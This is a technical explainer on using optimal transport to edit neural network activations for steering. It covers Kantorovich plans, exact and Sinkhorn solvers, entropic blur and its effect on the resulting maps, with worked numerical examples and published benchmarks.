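# Optimal transport for editing neural network activations: Kantorovich cost, Sinkhorn solvers and finite samples

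## Moving one set of activations onto another at least cost

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network does without retraining it. While the network runs, a program replaces some of the network's intermediate values, and the rest of the computation uses the replacements. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution of mass into another at the least cost. The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed its founding problem in 1781, in which a worker must shovel a heap of sand into a prescribed shape. It is now used in logistics, economics and image processing.

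Since 2024, several research groups have used optimal transport to edit neural network activations. They record a network's activations on, say, toxic text and non-toxic text, and look for the way to move the first set onto the second at the lowest transport cost. They then use the resulting rule to edit the network's activations on new text.

### Activations and how to edit them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector of numbers per token, often with several thousand entries, and the next layer takes these vectors as input. Each vector is called an activation, or in many papers a "hidden state" or "representation". One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass.

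To record activations, a researcher runs example texts through the model and saves the vectors that one layer produces. The source set comes from texts that lack the desired property, and the target set comes from texts that have it. For politer output, these would be rude and polite sentences respectively. The sets are small for machine learning. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) used hundreds of sentences. For picture styles in an image generator, it used 32 prompts per style, according to Apple's web summary of the work, which has the same title.

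A sentence yields one activation per token at every layer, so researchers have to decide which to use. Rodríguez and colleagues average over the tokens of a sentence. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) examine the activation of the last token. Examples can also come from robot control. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) steer robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They keep the activation at every position and label each one with the speed of the corresponding movement. Their two sets are the slowest and the fastest activations, each taken as the same fraction of the data, so the sets are about equal in size.

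An edit is a function T. During a forward pass the program intercepts the activation h at the chosen layer, computes T(h) and writes it back in place of h. Every later layer then works from T(h). The network's weights stay as they were, and switching the edit off restores the original model. Both Rodríguez and colleagues and Khayatan and colleagues add a dial, the strength α, and write back the mixture

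$$(1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,T(h),$$

so that 0 leaves the activation alone and 1 applies the full edit.

When several layers are edited at once, the edit at layer 1 changes the activations that reach layer 2. A map fitted to layer 2 of the unedited model would then be applied to activations that differ from those it was fitted to. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit the maps in order. They fit the first layer's map, run the examples through the model again with that map switched on, fit the second map to the activations that now reach the second layer, and repeat this for each later layer.

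### The difference in means and its limits

The simplest choice of T adds the same vector to every activation. Write $m_s$ for the mean of the source set and $m_t$ for the mean of the target set. The difference in means is the vector $m_t - m_s$, and the edit is

$$T(h) = h + (m_t - m_s).$$

Adding the difference in means moves the centre of the source set exactly onto the centre of the target set. It takes little compute and is hard to get wrong, and much of the field uses it or something close to it. Of the eight earlier methods that Rodríguez and colleagues tabulate, six only add a vector to the activation, and two of those six add the difference in means.

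A constant shift cannot change the shape of a set of activations. If the activations were dots on a sheet of paper, the source set might fill a long, thin, horizontal ellipse on the left and the target set a round disc on the right. Shifting the ellipse until its centre sits on the centre of the disc leaves its two tips sticking out on either side, where there are no target dots, while the top and bottom of the disc stay empty. Shifting it further or in another direction only makes the fit worse somewhere else. An activation from a tip of the ellipse lands in a region where the network may never have produced one without intervention, and the later layers must compute from it. Rodríguez and colleagues' main worry about constant shifts is that they push activations outside the range seen in training and so cause unwanted behaviour.

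Real activations have this problem. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the spread of individual coordinates differs between toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google. Khayatan and colleagues give a clearer example from SmolVLA, a small robot policy. At the layer they examined, a linear classifier distinguished fast-movement activations from slow-movement ones without error, so there is a direction that separates the two sets. They then shifted the fast activations along that direction by 2, 50 and 300 units and plotted the results in two dimensions. The shifted set did not lie on top of the slow one at any of these distances.

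A visible mismatch in the two-dimensional plot shows that the two sets also differ in the full space of thousands of dimensions, because the plot is a linear projection and sets that coincided in the full space would coincide in the plot too. The researchers shifted the activations along a classifier's direction where others would have used the difference in means, but this choice matters little, since shifting a set in any direction leaves its shape unchanged.

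Abdullaev and colleagues point to a different kind of mismatch, in which each set of activations contains several clusters and no single shift suits them all. They plot last-token activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, coloured by k-means group. The plots alone are weak evidence, because k-means divides any set of points into groups, even when the data has no real clusters. Their examples of harmful instructions that group together by topic are more persuasive.

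### Why match whole distributions

Toxic and non-toxic comments usually come from different people talking about different things, so the two sets of activations are unpaired. If each toxic sentence had a non-toxic counterpart, a researcher could fit T by ordinary regression from each activation to its counterpart's activation. Without pairs, the natural requirement is that the source activations, after the edit, have the same distribution as the target activations. A shift, which adds the same vector to every activation, meets this requirement only when the two distributions differ only in position.

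Matching the target distribution is far too weak a requirement on its own. A function could meet it while scattering the source activations over the target cloud in any order, for example by sending an activation from a sentence about cooking to a spot typical of football. Optimal transport selects the function that meets the requirement and moves the activations least. An activation also carries information besides the property being edited, such as the topic, the grammar and what the model is about to write, and a smaller move is more likely to leave this information intact. Abdullaev and colleagues call the optimal transformation the "least disruptive" one.

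Optimal transport does not guarantee that the edit with the lowest cost disturbs the network least. The usual choice is the squared Euclidean cost, where moving one unit of mass from x to y costs $\|x-y\|^2$, the sum of the squared differences over all coordinates. This cost treats every coordinate alike, but a network may well be sensitive to a small change in one direction and barely affected by a large change in another.

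### Monge's problem and Kantorovich's relaxation

Let μ be the distribution of source activations and ν the distribution of target activations. Monge's problem, with the squared cost, asks for the function with the lowest average price:

$$\min_{T}\int \|x-T(x)\|^2\,d\mu(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T_\#\mu=\nu.$$

The condition $T_\#\mu=\nu$ (read "T pushes μ forward to ν") means that, for any region of the space, the mass of μ that T sends there equals the mass that ν has there. A function T that satisfies this condition is called a transport map.

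Such a function may not exist. Suppose all the source mass sits at one point and the target mass is split equally between two points. A function gives each point a single destination, so it cannot divide the mass. A function also cannot move three source points of weight 1/3 onto two target points of weight 1/2, because no number of thirds adds up to a half. Peyré and Cuturi (2018) note in *Computational Optimal Transport* that a map never exists between finite sets when the target has more points than the source.

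Monge's problem is also hard to solve even when valid maps exist, because averaging two of them does not generally give another. The usual methods of convex optimisation move smoothly between candidates, so they do not apply.

In 1942 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich dropped the requirement of a single destination and let the mass at each point split. In place of a function, one now looks for a transport plan π, a joint distribution over pairs (x, y) that records how much mass goes from x to y. Adding up everything that leaves x must give the mass μ has there, and adding up everything that arrives at y must give the mass ν has there. With Π(μ, ν) for the set of all such plans, Kantorovich's problem is

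$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)}\int \|x-y\|^2\,d\pi(x,y).$$

The square root of this minimum, $W_2$, is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. It is a metric because it is zero only when μ and ν are identical, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality.

Kantorovich's version always has a solution for recorded activations. At least one valid plan always exists, though a poor one, in which every source point divides its mass among all the target points in proportion to their weights. For finite sets, a plan is a table of numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfies some linear equations. These tables form a closed and bounded set, on which a continuous cost always reaches its minimum. Peyré and Cuturi extend the argument to arbitrary distributions on compact spaces. Every transport map T is also a plan, one that sends all the mass at x to T(x),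 so the relaxation cannot raise the minimum cost.

Brenier's theorem, from around 1990, gives conditions under which the relaxation is unnecessary for the squared Euclidean cost. If μ has a density (it spreads its mass smoothly, with no lumps at single points) and both distributions have finite variance, then the optimal plan is unique and never splits mass. The plan is therefore a transport map, and this map is the gradient of a convex function, which generalizes the increasing optimal map on a line. The theorem applies to the smooth distribution from which we assume the recorded activations were drawn. The recorded activations themselves are a finite set of points, so the theorem doesn't cover them and we need the plan.

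Peyré and Cuturi also give an identity that shows exactly how much a mean shift accomplishes. Write $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\nu$ for the two distributions after sliding each so that its mean is zero. Then

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\|m_t-m_s\|^2+W_2^2(\tilde\mu,\tilde\nu).$$

With squared Euclidean cost, the minimum transport cost is the squared distance between the means plus a second term that depends only on the shapes of the two distributions. A mean shift leaves the second term unchanged. If the shapes match, as with two Gaussians that have the same covariance, this term is zero and the mean shift is the optimal map. Otherwise, it measures the cost that remains after the shift, and a researcher could compute it from the recorded activations before deciding whether to use a more elaborate method.

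### The problem with recorded samples

In practice μ and ν are n source activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and m target activations $y_1,\dots,y_m$. Nobody has a reason to favour one recording over another, so each source activation gets weight 1/n and each target activation weight 1/m. The prices fill a cost matrix C with n rows and m columns, where $C_{ij}=\|x_i-y_j\|^2$. The plan is a table P of the same size, and the problem becomes

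$$\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=\frac1n\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_i P_{ij}=\frac1m\ \text{ for every } j.$$

This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Khayatan and colleagues write their robot problem in this form before approximating it.

The smallest interesting case has two source points on a line, at 0 and 1, and two target points, at 2 and 4. Each point has weight 1/2. The squared distances are:

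| | to 2 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 4 | 16 |
| from 1 | 1 | 9 |

One option keeps the order of the points and sends 0 to 2 and 1 to 4, for an average cost of (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. The other crosses them and sends 0 to 4 and 1 to 2, for an average cost of (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. The crossed matching includes the lowest-cost move in the table, from 1 to 2, but its average is higher because the point at 0 must then make the highest-cost move. A method that sends each activation to its nearest target would make the same mistake or, worse, send both points to 2 and none to 4.

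Plans that split mass lie between the two matchings. If an amount p goes from 0 to 2, the row and column sums require p to go from 1 to 4, and 1/2 − p to go from 0 to 4 and from 1 to 2. The total cost is 13p + 17(1/2 − p) = 8.5 − 4p. This is linear in p, so its minimum is at an end of the permitted range, here p = 1/2, where no mass is split. The evenly spread plan, p = 1/4, costs 7.5.

The same four points illustrate the identity for mean shifts. The means are 0.5 and 3, so they differ by 2.5, which squared is 6.25. Adding 2.5 to the source points moves them to 2.5 and 3.5, each half a unit from its target. The remaining squared distance is 0.25, and 6.25 + 0.25 = 6.5. A shift leaves the source points one unit apart, but the targets are two units apart, so a map that reaches them must also increase the spacing between the points.

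When n = m and all the weights are equal, as in the example, some optimal plan is always a one-to-one matching. This is because the permitted tables form a many-sided solid whose corners are exactly the one-to-one matchings (Birkhoff's theorem), and a linear cost always reaches its minimum at a corner. Ties are possible. Peyré and Cuturi give the example of a square with sources at the ends of one diagonal and targets at the ends of the other, where both matchings cost the same and so does any blend of them. An exact tie is very unlikely with real activations.

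If the two sets differ in size, some mass generally has to split, but the splitting is limited because a corner of the solid has at most n + m − 1 nonzero entries. For 2,000 source and 3,000 target activations, the table has six million cells, and an optimal plan needs at most 4,999 nonzero cells.

When the points lie on a line, sorting both sets and matching them in order is always optimal. Take two sources a ≤ b and two targets c ≤ d. Matching a to d and b to c raises the total cost by 2(b − a)(d − c) compared with keeping the order. This amount is never negative, so any matching can be put in order one pair at a time without increasing the total cost. Activations have thousands of coordinates and no natural order, so sorting doesn't work for whole vectors. Trying every matching is also infeasible, because 70 points already allow more than 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

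### How exact solvers work, and what they cost

The standard exact method for the general problem is the network simplex algorithm. It starts from some corner, such as the crossed matching above, and looks for a loop of changes that lowers the cost. Moving more mass from 0 to 2 means moving less from 1 to 2, more from 1 to 4, and less from 0 to 4. Each unit of mass moved around this loop changes the cost by 4 − 1 + 9 − 16 = −4. Half a unit is available, so the change lowers the total cost from 8.5 to 6.5.

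The algorithm keeps a number $f_i$ for each source point and a number $g_j$ for each target point, and uses them to determine when to stop. If $f_i+g_j\le C_{ij}$ for every pair, no plan can cost less than the average of the $f_i$ plus the average of the $g_j$. In the example, $f=(0,-3)$ and $g=(4,12)$ satisfy all four inequalities, and their averages, −1.5 and 8, add up to 6.5. The order-preserving plan costs exactly 6.5, so it is optimal. The same check works for problems of any size, so a user of an exact solver can verify its answer.

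POT, a widely used open-source Python library for optimal transport, implements a variant of the network simplex, according to *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026). For equal-sized sets with uniform weights, specialised matching algorithms such as the Hungarian and Jonker–Volgenant algorithms also apply. The scientific library SciPy includes a version of the Jonker–Volgenant algorithm.

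The worst-case running time grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of points. *Optimal Transport for Network Comparison* (2026) gives it as O(n³ log n) for n points on each side, and Peyré and Cuturi quote a bound for the network simplex with another logarithmic factor that depends on the largest cost. Doubling the sample therefore multiplies the worst-case time by more than eight.

A standard solver stores the whole cost matrix, so memory grows with the square of the number of points per side. At eight bytes per number, 2,000 points per side need 32 megabytes, 10,000 need 800 megabytes, and 100,000 need 80 gigabytes. The number of coordinates in each activation vector matters only while the program fills in the matrix, because the solver then uses the matrix alone. For 2,000 activations per side with 4,000 coordinates each, filling it in takes about 16 billion multiplications,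 or about a second on an ordinary processor.

Growth rates do not settle whether a few thousand points are too many, and measured times are more useful. Kamenetsky (2026), in *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching*, timed SciPy's matching routine on a modest machine with two processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory:

| Points per side | Time for the exact solution |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01 s |
| 8,000 | 11.5 s |

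The machine ran out of memory near 12,000 points. An AI agent designed, ran and wrote up these experiments under Kamenetsky's direction. It compared the exact solver against its own untuned approximate solvers, so the very large speed-ups it reported deserve little weight. The exact solver's timings are more reliable because they come from a standard routine that anyone can run. However, the test points lay in a plane. Points with thousands of coordinates would give a different pattern of transport costs, which could make the solver take more steps, so the timings are only a guide to the order of magnitude.

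*CT-OT Flow* (2025), which presents a method for reconstructing motion from snapshots, compared the network simplex on a single processor thread with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which solves a blurred version of the problem, on a data-centre graphics card. Sinkhorn was faster only above about 10,000 points, and it ran out of the card's 40 gigabytes of memory near 30,000. Sinkhorn can also be slow when the blur is very slight. In the tests of *Inexact Bregman Sparse Newton Method for Efficient Optimal Transport* (2026), POT's Sinkhorn solver ran with such a blur for 25 seconds on 1,000 points and 774 seconds on 5,000, and both times it stopped well short of the requested accuracy.

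Most steering problems are small by comparison. With one averaged activation per sentence, a problem with a few hundred sentences can be solved exactly in hundredths of a second. Kamenetsky found that the time grows roughly with the cube of the sample size, so scaling down from 8,000 points suggests about 0.2 seconds for 2,000 activations per side, or five or six seconds in all for a separate problem at each of 30 layers. Size becomes an obstacle when researchers keep an activation for every token or every moment of a robot's movement. For example, 500 sentences of 40 tokens give 20,000 points per side. A cubic extrapolation from the 8,000-point timing suggests about three minutes per layer, and the cost matrix takes up 3.2 gigabytes, which is slow but still feasible on a workstation. At 100,000 points the matrix alone is too large for most machines, so some approximation is unavoidable.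 Below about 10,000 points, running time is a weak reason to give up the exact plan, and a blurred plan has to be justified by how it behaves when the sample is noisy or when a new activation arrives.

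## Entropic regularisation and the Sinkhorn algorithm

A blurred plan comes from adding one term to the linear programme. The entropy of a plan is

$$H(P)=-\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}.$$

It is small when a few cells of the table hold all the mass and large when the mass lies evenly over many cells. The entropic problem keeps the same row and column sums and asks for

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}-\varepsilon H(P),$$

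where the user picks ε > 0. With ε near 0, the solution is close to the exact plan. As ε grows, it approaches the independent plan, in which every source point divides its mass among all the target points in proportion to their weights. Many papers replace −H(P) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to the independent plan, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With the row and column sums fixed, the two objectives differ only by a constant, so they have the same solution.

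Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, brought this problem into machine learning, although transport planners had long known it. Cuturi considered exact plans implausible because they use very few cells, and argued that a smoother plan with a low cost is more informative. On large problems, Cuturi's solver also ran more than 100,000 times faster than two exact solvers on the same processor, but those were public packages from 1997 and 2009, and Cuturi's solver stopped at a loose tolerance. The advantage is far smaller today because SciPy now quickly solves problems with thousands of points.

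### From the entropy term to an algorithm

The entropy term gives the solution a simple form. Attach a multiplier $f_i$ to each row constraint and $g_j$ to each column constraint. At the minimum, the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to every cell is zero:

$$C_{ij}+\varepsilon(\log P_{ij}+1)-f_i-g_j=0.$$

Solving for $P_{ij}$ gives

$$P_{ij}=u_i\,K_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon},$$

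where $u_i$ depends only on $f_i$ and $v_j$ only on $g_j$. The plan is therefore a fixed matrix K with each row multiplied by one number and each column by another, which reduces nm unknowns to n + m. Because the objective is strictly convex, there is exactly one solution. Every cell of it is positive, so each source activation sends at least a trace of mass to every target activation.

It remains to find multipliers that give the right sums. The Sinkhorn algorithm, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Sinkhorn, does this by correcting rows and columns in turn:

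1. Compute K from the cost matrix and set every $v_j$ to 1.
2. Set $u_i=\dfrac{1/n}{\sum_j K_{ij}v_j}$, so that every row of the plan sums to 1/n.
3. Set $v_j=\dfrac{1/m}{\sum_i K_{ij}u_i}$, so that every column sums to 1/m. This usually disturbs the row sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the row sums are close enough to 1/n.

Each round consists of two matrix–vector products and some divisions, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) well.

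For the four-point example with ε = 2, the matrix K is

| | to 2 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 0.1353 | 0.0003 |
| from 1 | 0.6065 | 0.0111 |

After the first row correction, both rows sum to 1/2, but the target at 2 receives 0.990 of the mass and the target at 4 receives 0.010. The column correction multiplies the second column by about 49. The column sums are then correct, but the rows sum to 0.312 and 0.688. A second round brings the row sums to 0.462 and 0.538, and a third brings them to 0.492 and 0.508.

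For a table this small, there is also a formula for the end point. Multiplying a row or a column by a constant does not change the ratio $P_{11}P_{22}/(P_{12}P_{21})$, so the final plan has the same ratio as K, which is $e^{(16+1-4-9)/\varepsilon}=e^{4/\varepsilon}$. The row and column sums require $P_{11}=P_{22}=p$ and $P_{12}=P_{21}=\tfrac12-p$. Hence $p/(\tfrac12-p)=e^{2/\varepsilon}$, and the share of mass that keeps its right partner (0 with 2, and 1 with 4) is

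$$\frac{e^{2/\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2/\varepsilon}}.$$

At ε = 2 this share is 73%.

Stopping the Sinkhorn algorithm early leaves a plan whose row and column sums are slightly wrong. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*, give a repair that takes little computation. It scales down the rows whose sums are too large, then does the same for the columns, and finally spreads the missing mass in proportion to the remaining shortfall in each row and column. In the example, repairing the plan after three rounds gives 0.3636 in each of the two right cells and 0.1364 in each of the two wrong ones. The sums are then exact, and the values are close to the true 0.3655 and 0.1345.

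### Why a small ε is hard to compute

A small ε causes two problems. The first is underflow, where the computer stores very small numbers as zero. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a positive number below about $e^{-745}$. At ε = 0.01, the costs of reaching the target at 4 give $e^{-1600}$ and $e^{-900}$ in the second column of K. Both are stored as zero, so step 3 divides by zero.

The standard remedy is to work with logarithms. With the Kullback–Leibler form of the penalty and equal weights, the row step becomes

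$$f_i\leftarrow-\varepsilon\log\sum_j \frac1m\exp\!\Big(\frac{g_j-C_{ij}}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

and the column step exchanges the roles of f and g. The program subtracts the largest exponent before it exponentiates and adds it back afterwards, so at least one term in the sum equals 1 before weighting and the logarithm is always finite. The right-hand side is a smoothed minimum of $C_{ij}-g_j$ over the targets. As ε shrinks, it approaches the ordinary minimum, and f and g approach numbers of the kind that an exact solver uses to prove its plan optimal.

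Even when the solver works with logarithms, rounding errors can spoil the result if the activations lie far from the origin. Klein, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings* with 8,192 points in 128 dimensions. They added 5 to every coordinate of the target points and ran the solver in single precision. For small ε, the version with squared Euclidean costs failed to converge within 50,000 iterations. They recommend using the negative dot product $-x_i\cdot y_j$ as the cost instead. This gives the same plan if ε is halved, because $\|x-y\|^2$ expands to $\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y$, and f and g absorb the first two terms. For the same reason, subtracting each set's mean from its activations before solving does not change the plan either.

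The second problem is slow convergence, which using logarithms does not fix. In the four-point example with ε = 2, each round cuts the error in the row sums to about a fifth of its previous value, and nine rounds bring it below one millionth. With ε = 0.1, the error after k rounds is almost exactly 1/(4k), so the same accuracy takes 250,000 rounds. A sharp plan leaves most cells nearly empty, so a correction in one row reaches the other rows only through the few cells that still hold mass. This is probably also why POT's Sinkhorn solver stopped short of the requested accuracy when the blur was very slight.

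Altschuler and colleagues proved a general limit on the number of steps. Let δ be the total error allowed in the row and column sums, s the sum of all entries of K, and ℓ its smallest entry. Counting each row or column correction as one step, the algorithm needs at most

$$\frac{4}{\delta^2}\,\log\frac{s}{\ell}$$

steps. The proof follows a single quantity that falls at every step. It can fall by at most log(s/ℓ) in total, and as long as the sums are off by more than δ, each step lowers it by at least δ²/4. Since ℓ is $e^{-C_{\max}/\varepsilon}$, the bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of points enters only through a logarithm.

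They also show how to get within τ of the exact optimal cost. For n points per side, they set ε to τ/(4 log n), run the algorithm until δ is at most τ/(8 $C_{\max}$), and then repair the sums. The procedure takes time of order $n^2C_{\max}^3\log n/\tau^3$. The cost matrix has n² entries, so the running time is nearly linear in the size of the input, whereas the running time of exact solvers grows roughly with n³.

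The constants in this guarantee are too large for it to be useful in planning a computation. For 2,000 points per side and an accuracy of 1% of the largest cost, the upper bound is about eight billion steps, each involving four million matrix entries. SciPy's exact routine would solve a problem of this size in a fraction of a second.

Actual iteration counts are much lower. In *FlashSinkhorn*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) report 2,000 iterations at ε = 0.10, 4,000 at 0.05 and 5,000 at 0.01 for a problem with 10,000 points per side in 64 dimensions, where the optimal value was about 73. Klein and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 iterations and added momentum after the first 2,000, which made each update overshoot slightly. All but a few of their runs converged. Another common technique is to start with a large ε and lower it in stages, beginning each stage from the previous f and g.

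### What blurring does to the destinations

An edit needs one destination for each activation, but an entropic plan sends every activation to all the targets at once. The usual solution is barycentric projection, which takes the average of the targets, weighted by how much mass the plan sends to each:

$$T_\varepsilon(x_i)=n\sum_j P_{ij}\,y_j.$$

In the four-point example, the exact destinations are 2 and 4, and blurring pulls them together:

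| ε | Share with right partner | Destination of 0 | Destination of 1 | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 100% | 2 | 4 | 6.50 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 2.04 | 3.96 | 6.54 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 2.54 | 3.46 | 7.04 |
| 20 | 52.5% | 2.95 | 3.05 | 7.45 |

The mean of the destinations is 3 in every row, because the column sums fix each target's total weight, however the plan divides it. As ε grows, the destinations move toward the target mean, and at ε = 20 the plan sends both source points to almost the same place. An edit built from such a plan erases the differences between activations, including those unrelated to the property being edited.

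Shifting by the difference in means sends the same points to 2.5 and 3.5. At ε = 2, the averaged destinations are slightly further from the correct ones than these are. The two methods are equally accurate at about ε = 1.8, and above that the transport solution gives a worse map in this example than the difference in means.

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proves the corresponding result for steering methods that transport clusters of activations. Under any transport plan, the average displacement of the clusters, weighted by cluster size, equals the difference in means. Changing ε therefore leaves the average displacement over the source set the same and affects only how much the displacement varies between regions.

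A formula for Gaussian distributions shows which directions shrink first. Pooladian, Cuturi and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Debiaser Beware*, give the entropic map between two Gaussians in closed form. When source and target are identical, the right map leaves every point alone. Along a direction with variance σ², the entropic map instead multiplies a point's distance from the mean by

$$\sqrt{1+r^2}-r,\qquad r=\frac{\varepsilon}{4\sigma^2},$$

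where ε refers to the squared Euclidean cost used here. At ε = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps 98% of its spread, but a direction with variance 0.01 keeps only 19%. Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, so an ε that looks harmless beside the total transport cost can still flatten the weaker directions. The formula describes the underlying distributions, and a plan computed from a finite sample also carries sampling error.

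### Choosing ε

The algorithm uses ε only in the ratio C/ε, so a value of ε is meaningful only relative to the size of the costs. If every activation were ten times longer, every cost would be a hundred times larger, and ε = 2 would blur as little as ε = 0.02 did before. Pooladian and colleagues and Klein and colleagues define the cost as half the squared distance, so their ε = 1 corresponds to ε = 2 here.

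The simplest convention is to use a fixed regularisation strength. Ye and colleagues use 0.1 for most of their benchmarks. This works when the data are already on a standard scale, as when Pooladian and colleagues scaled cell measurements to fit inside a ball of radius 1. A fixed value is risky for activations, because their size differs between layers and models.

The more common choice in steering is a multiple of the median cost. Makarov sets ε = c · median(C), which makes c comparable across layers and models. The plan between clusters is sharp at c = 0.01 and strongly blurred at c = 1, the "adaptive" setting in the code that Abdullaev and colleagues released. Raising c to 1 in one of Makarov's sharp maps destroyed the generated text at high strength. Cuturi also set ε relative to the median. When he classified images of handwritten digits, an ε of one ninth of the median pixel distance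 usually performed best in cross-validation, and the blurred distance classified digits better than the exact one. However, this result concerns a distance between images, and a plan can give a good distance even if its averaged destinations are poor.

Setting ε to c times the median cost causes a problem for steering, because the median grows with the distance between the two sets' means. In the four-point example the median is 6.5, so c = 1 gives destinations of 2.85 and 3.15. If both targets move 10 units further away, the plan at any fixed ε stays the same, because the shift changes each cost by one amount that depends only on the source point and another that depends only on the target point, and f and g absorb both. But the median rises to 156.5, and c = 1 now sends both points to about 13.0, midway between the targets, so the information about shape is lost. Subtracting each set's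 mean first lowers the median to 1.25. The destinations for the original targets are then 2.34 and 3.66, and shifting both targets no longer changes ε or the plan.

Klein and colleagues reject the mean, the median and the maximum for a related reason. Adding a constant to every cost raises all three but leaves the plan unchanged. They use the standard deviation of the costs instead. In high dimensions, it can be much smaller than the other three. For two standard Gaussian clouds in 4,000 dimensions, the squared distance between a random source and a random target averages 8,000, with a standard deviation of only about 180. An ε equal to the median would be about 45 times the differences that distinguish a good partner from a bad one. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the ratio will be smaller, but the problem remains. Distance between the means can also raise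 the standard deviation. Moving the targets 10 units away in the four-point example raises it from 5.7 to 28, so centring the two sets first is a sensible precaution with any of these conventions.

One can also skip the question of units and measure how blurred the finished plan is. For n points on each side with equal weights, Klein and colleagues compute

$$\frac{H(P)}{\log n}-1,$$

which is 0 for a one-to-one matching and 1 for the independent plan. The plans in the table above score 0.13 at ε = 0.5, 0.84 at ε = 2 and 0.998 at ε = 20. Papers on steering would be easier to compare if they reported this number beside ε.

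### Sinkhorn divergences

Blurring also distorts the distance. The entropic cost from a distribution to itself should be zero, but it is positive because the blurred plan moves mass even when nothing needs to move. Write $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ for the minimum of the entropic problem with the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts the two self-costs:

$$S_\varepsilon(\mu,\nu)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\mu,\nu)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\mu,\mu)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\nu,\nu).$$

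The Sinkhorn divergence is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. In the four-point example at ε = 2, the entropic objective is 7.26 and the Sinkhorn divergence is 6.47, while the true squared Wasserstein distance is 6.5. Pooladian and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that the error of the entropic objective is of order ε log(1/ε), and that the Sinkhorn divergence reduces it to order ε² for smooth distributions.

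Whether the same correction repairs the map is less clear, and this is what Pooladian and colleagues set out to determine. Their corrected map solves one more entropic problem, from the source set to itself, and adds back the movement that this problem should not have produced:

$$T^D_\varepsilon(x)=T_\varepsilon(x)+\big(x-T^{\text{self}}_\varepsilon(x)\big).$$

At ε = 2, this improves the four-point destinations from 2.54 and 3.46 to 2.16 and 3.84. At ε = 0.5, it worsens them from 2.04 and 3.96 to 1.92 and 4.08, because the corrected map overshoots by more than the original fell short. As ε grows without limit, the plain entropic map sends everything to the target mean, while the corrected map shifts every point by the difference in means. The corrected map is therefore safer when ε is far too large, though not always more accurate. If the source has variance 1 and the target has variance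 0.1 in each direction, sending everything to the target mean gives a squared error of 0.1 per direction, while the mean shift gives 0.47.

Pooladian and colleagues prove that, for Gaussians with known parameters and a small ε, the correction reduces the squared error of the map from order ε² to order ε⁴. But they also prove that, for any ε below 1, there are pairs of distributions for which the corrected map is worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

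Their experiments with samples also gave mixed results. The correction reduced the error more than tenfold for a smooth map on a five-dimensional cube, but between Gaussians in 15 dimensions it made the map worse at every ε up to 1. On gene measurements from cells, reduced to 30 dimensions, the uncorrected map became the better one as ε shrank. They suspect that the extra self-transport problem adds its own sampling noise. Activations have far more than 15 dimensions and the samples are small, so a researcher should test the correction on held-out activations before using it in a steering map.

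### Very large problems

Newer Sinkhorn solvers avoid storing the whole cost matrix. They compute the costs one block at a time, discard each block after use and recompute it in the next round. This takes more arithmetic, but only the points and the two vectors f and g have to stay in memory.

Klein and colleagues took this approach to 2,097,152 points per side, for which the full matrix would have had more than four trillion entries. They divided the work among 8 or 16 data-centre GPUs. Their purpose was to train flow models, neural networks that gradually turn random noise into images. Training needs pairs of a noise vector and an image, and the usual practice is to pair them at random. Earlier work had paired them by optimal transport, typically in batches of about 256. Klein and colleagues used much larger batches and varied ε from 0.001 to 1 times the standard deviation of the costs.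 For 64 × 64-pixel images with 12,288 coordinates each, and ε at 0.1 times the standard deviation, they report these scores on FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better):

| Points per side | FID with 4 generation steps | FID with about 270 steps |
|---|---|---|
| random pairing | 80.1 | 9.32 |
| 4,096 | 50.3 | 9.39 |
| 32,768 | 48.8 | 9.08 |
| 131,072 | 46.9 | 8.99 |

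The transport plan helps a great deal with few generation steps, and 4,096 points are enough to get about nine tenths of the gain. With many steps, the differences are small. Sharper plans generally did better, though less clearly in the higher-dimensional synthetic tests, and the paper recommends a score of around 0.1 on its 0-to-1 blur scale. The experiments used the learning rate and other training settings from earlier work at every batch size, so some comparisons might change with tuning.

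These results only partly apply to steering. Klein and colleagues draw individual pairs from the plan, so each noise vector is still paired with a real image even when the plan is blurred. Barycentric projection averages the targets, which reduces the spread of the destinations. Blurring that is harmless in flow training could therefore still damage an edit.

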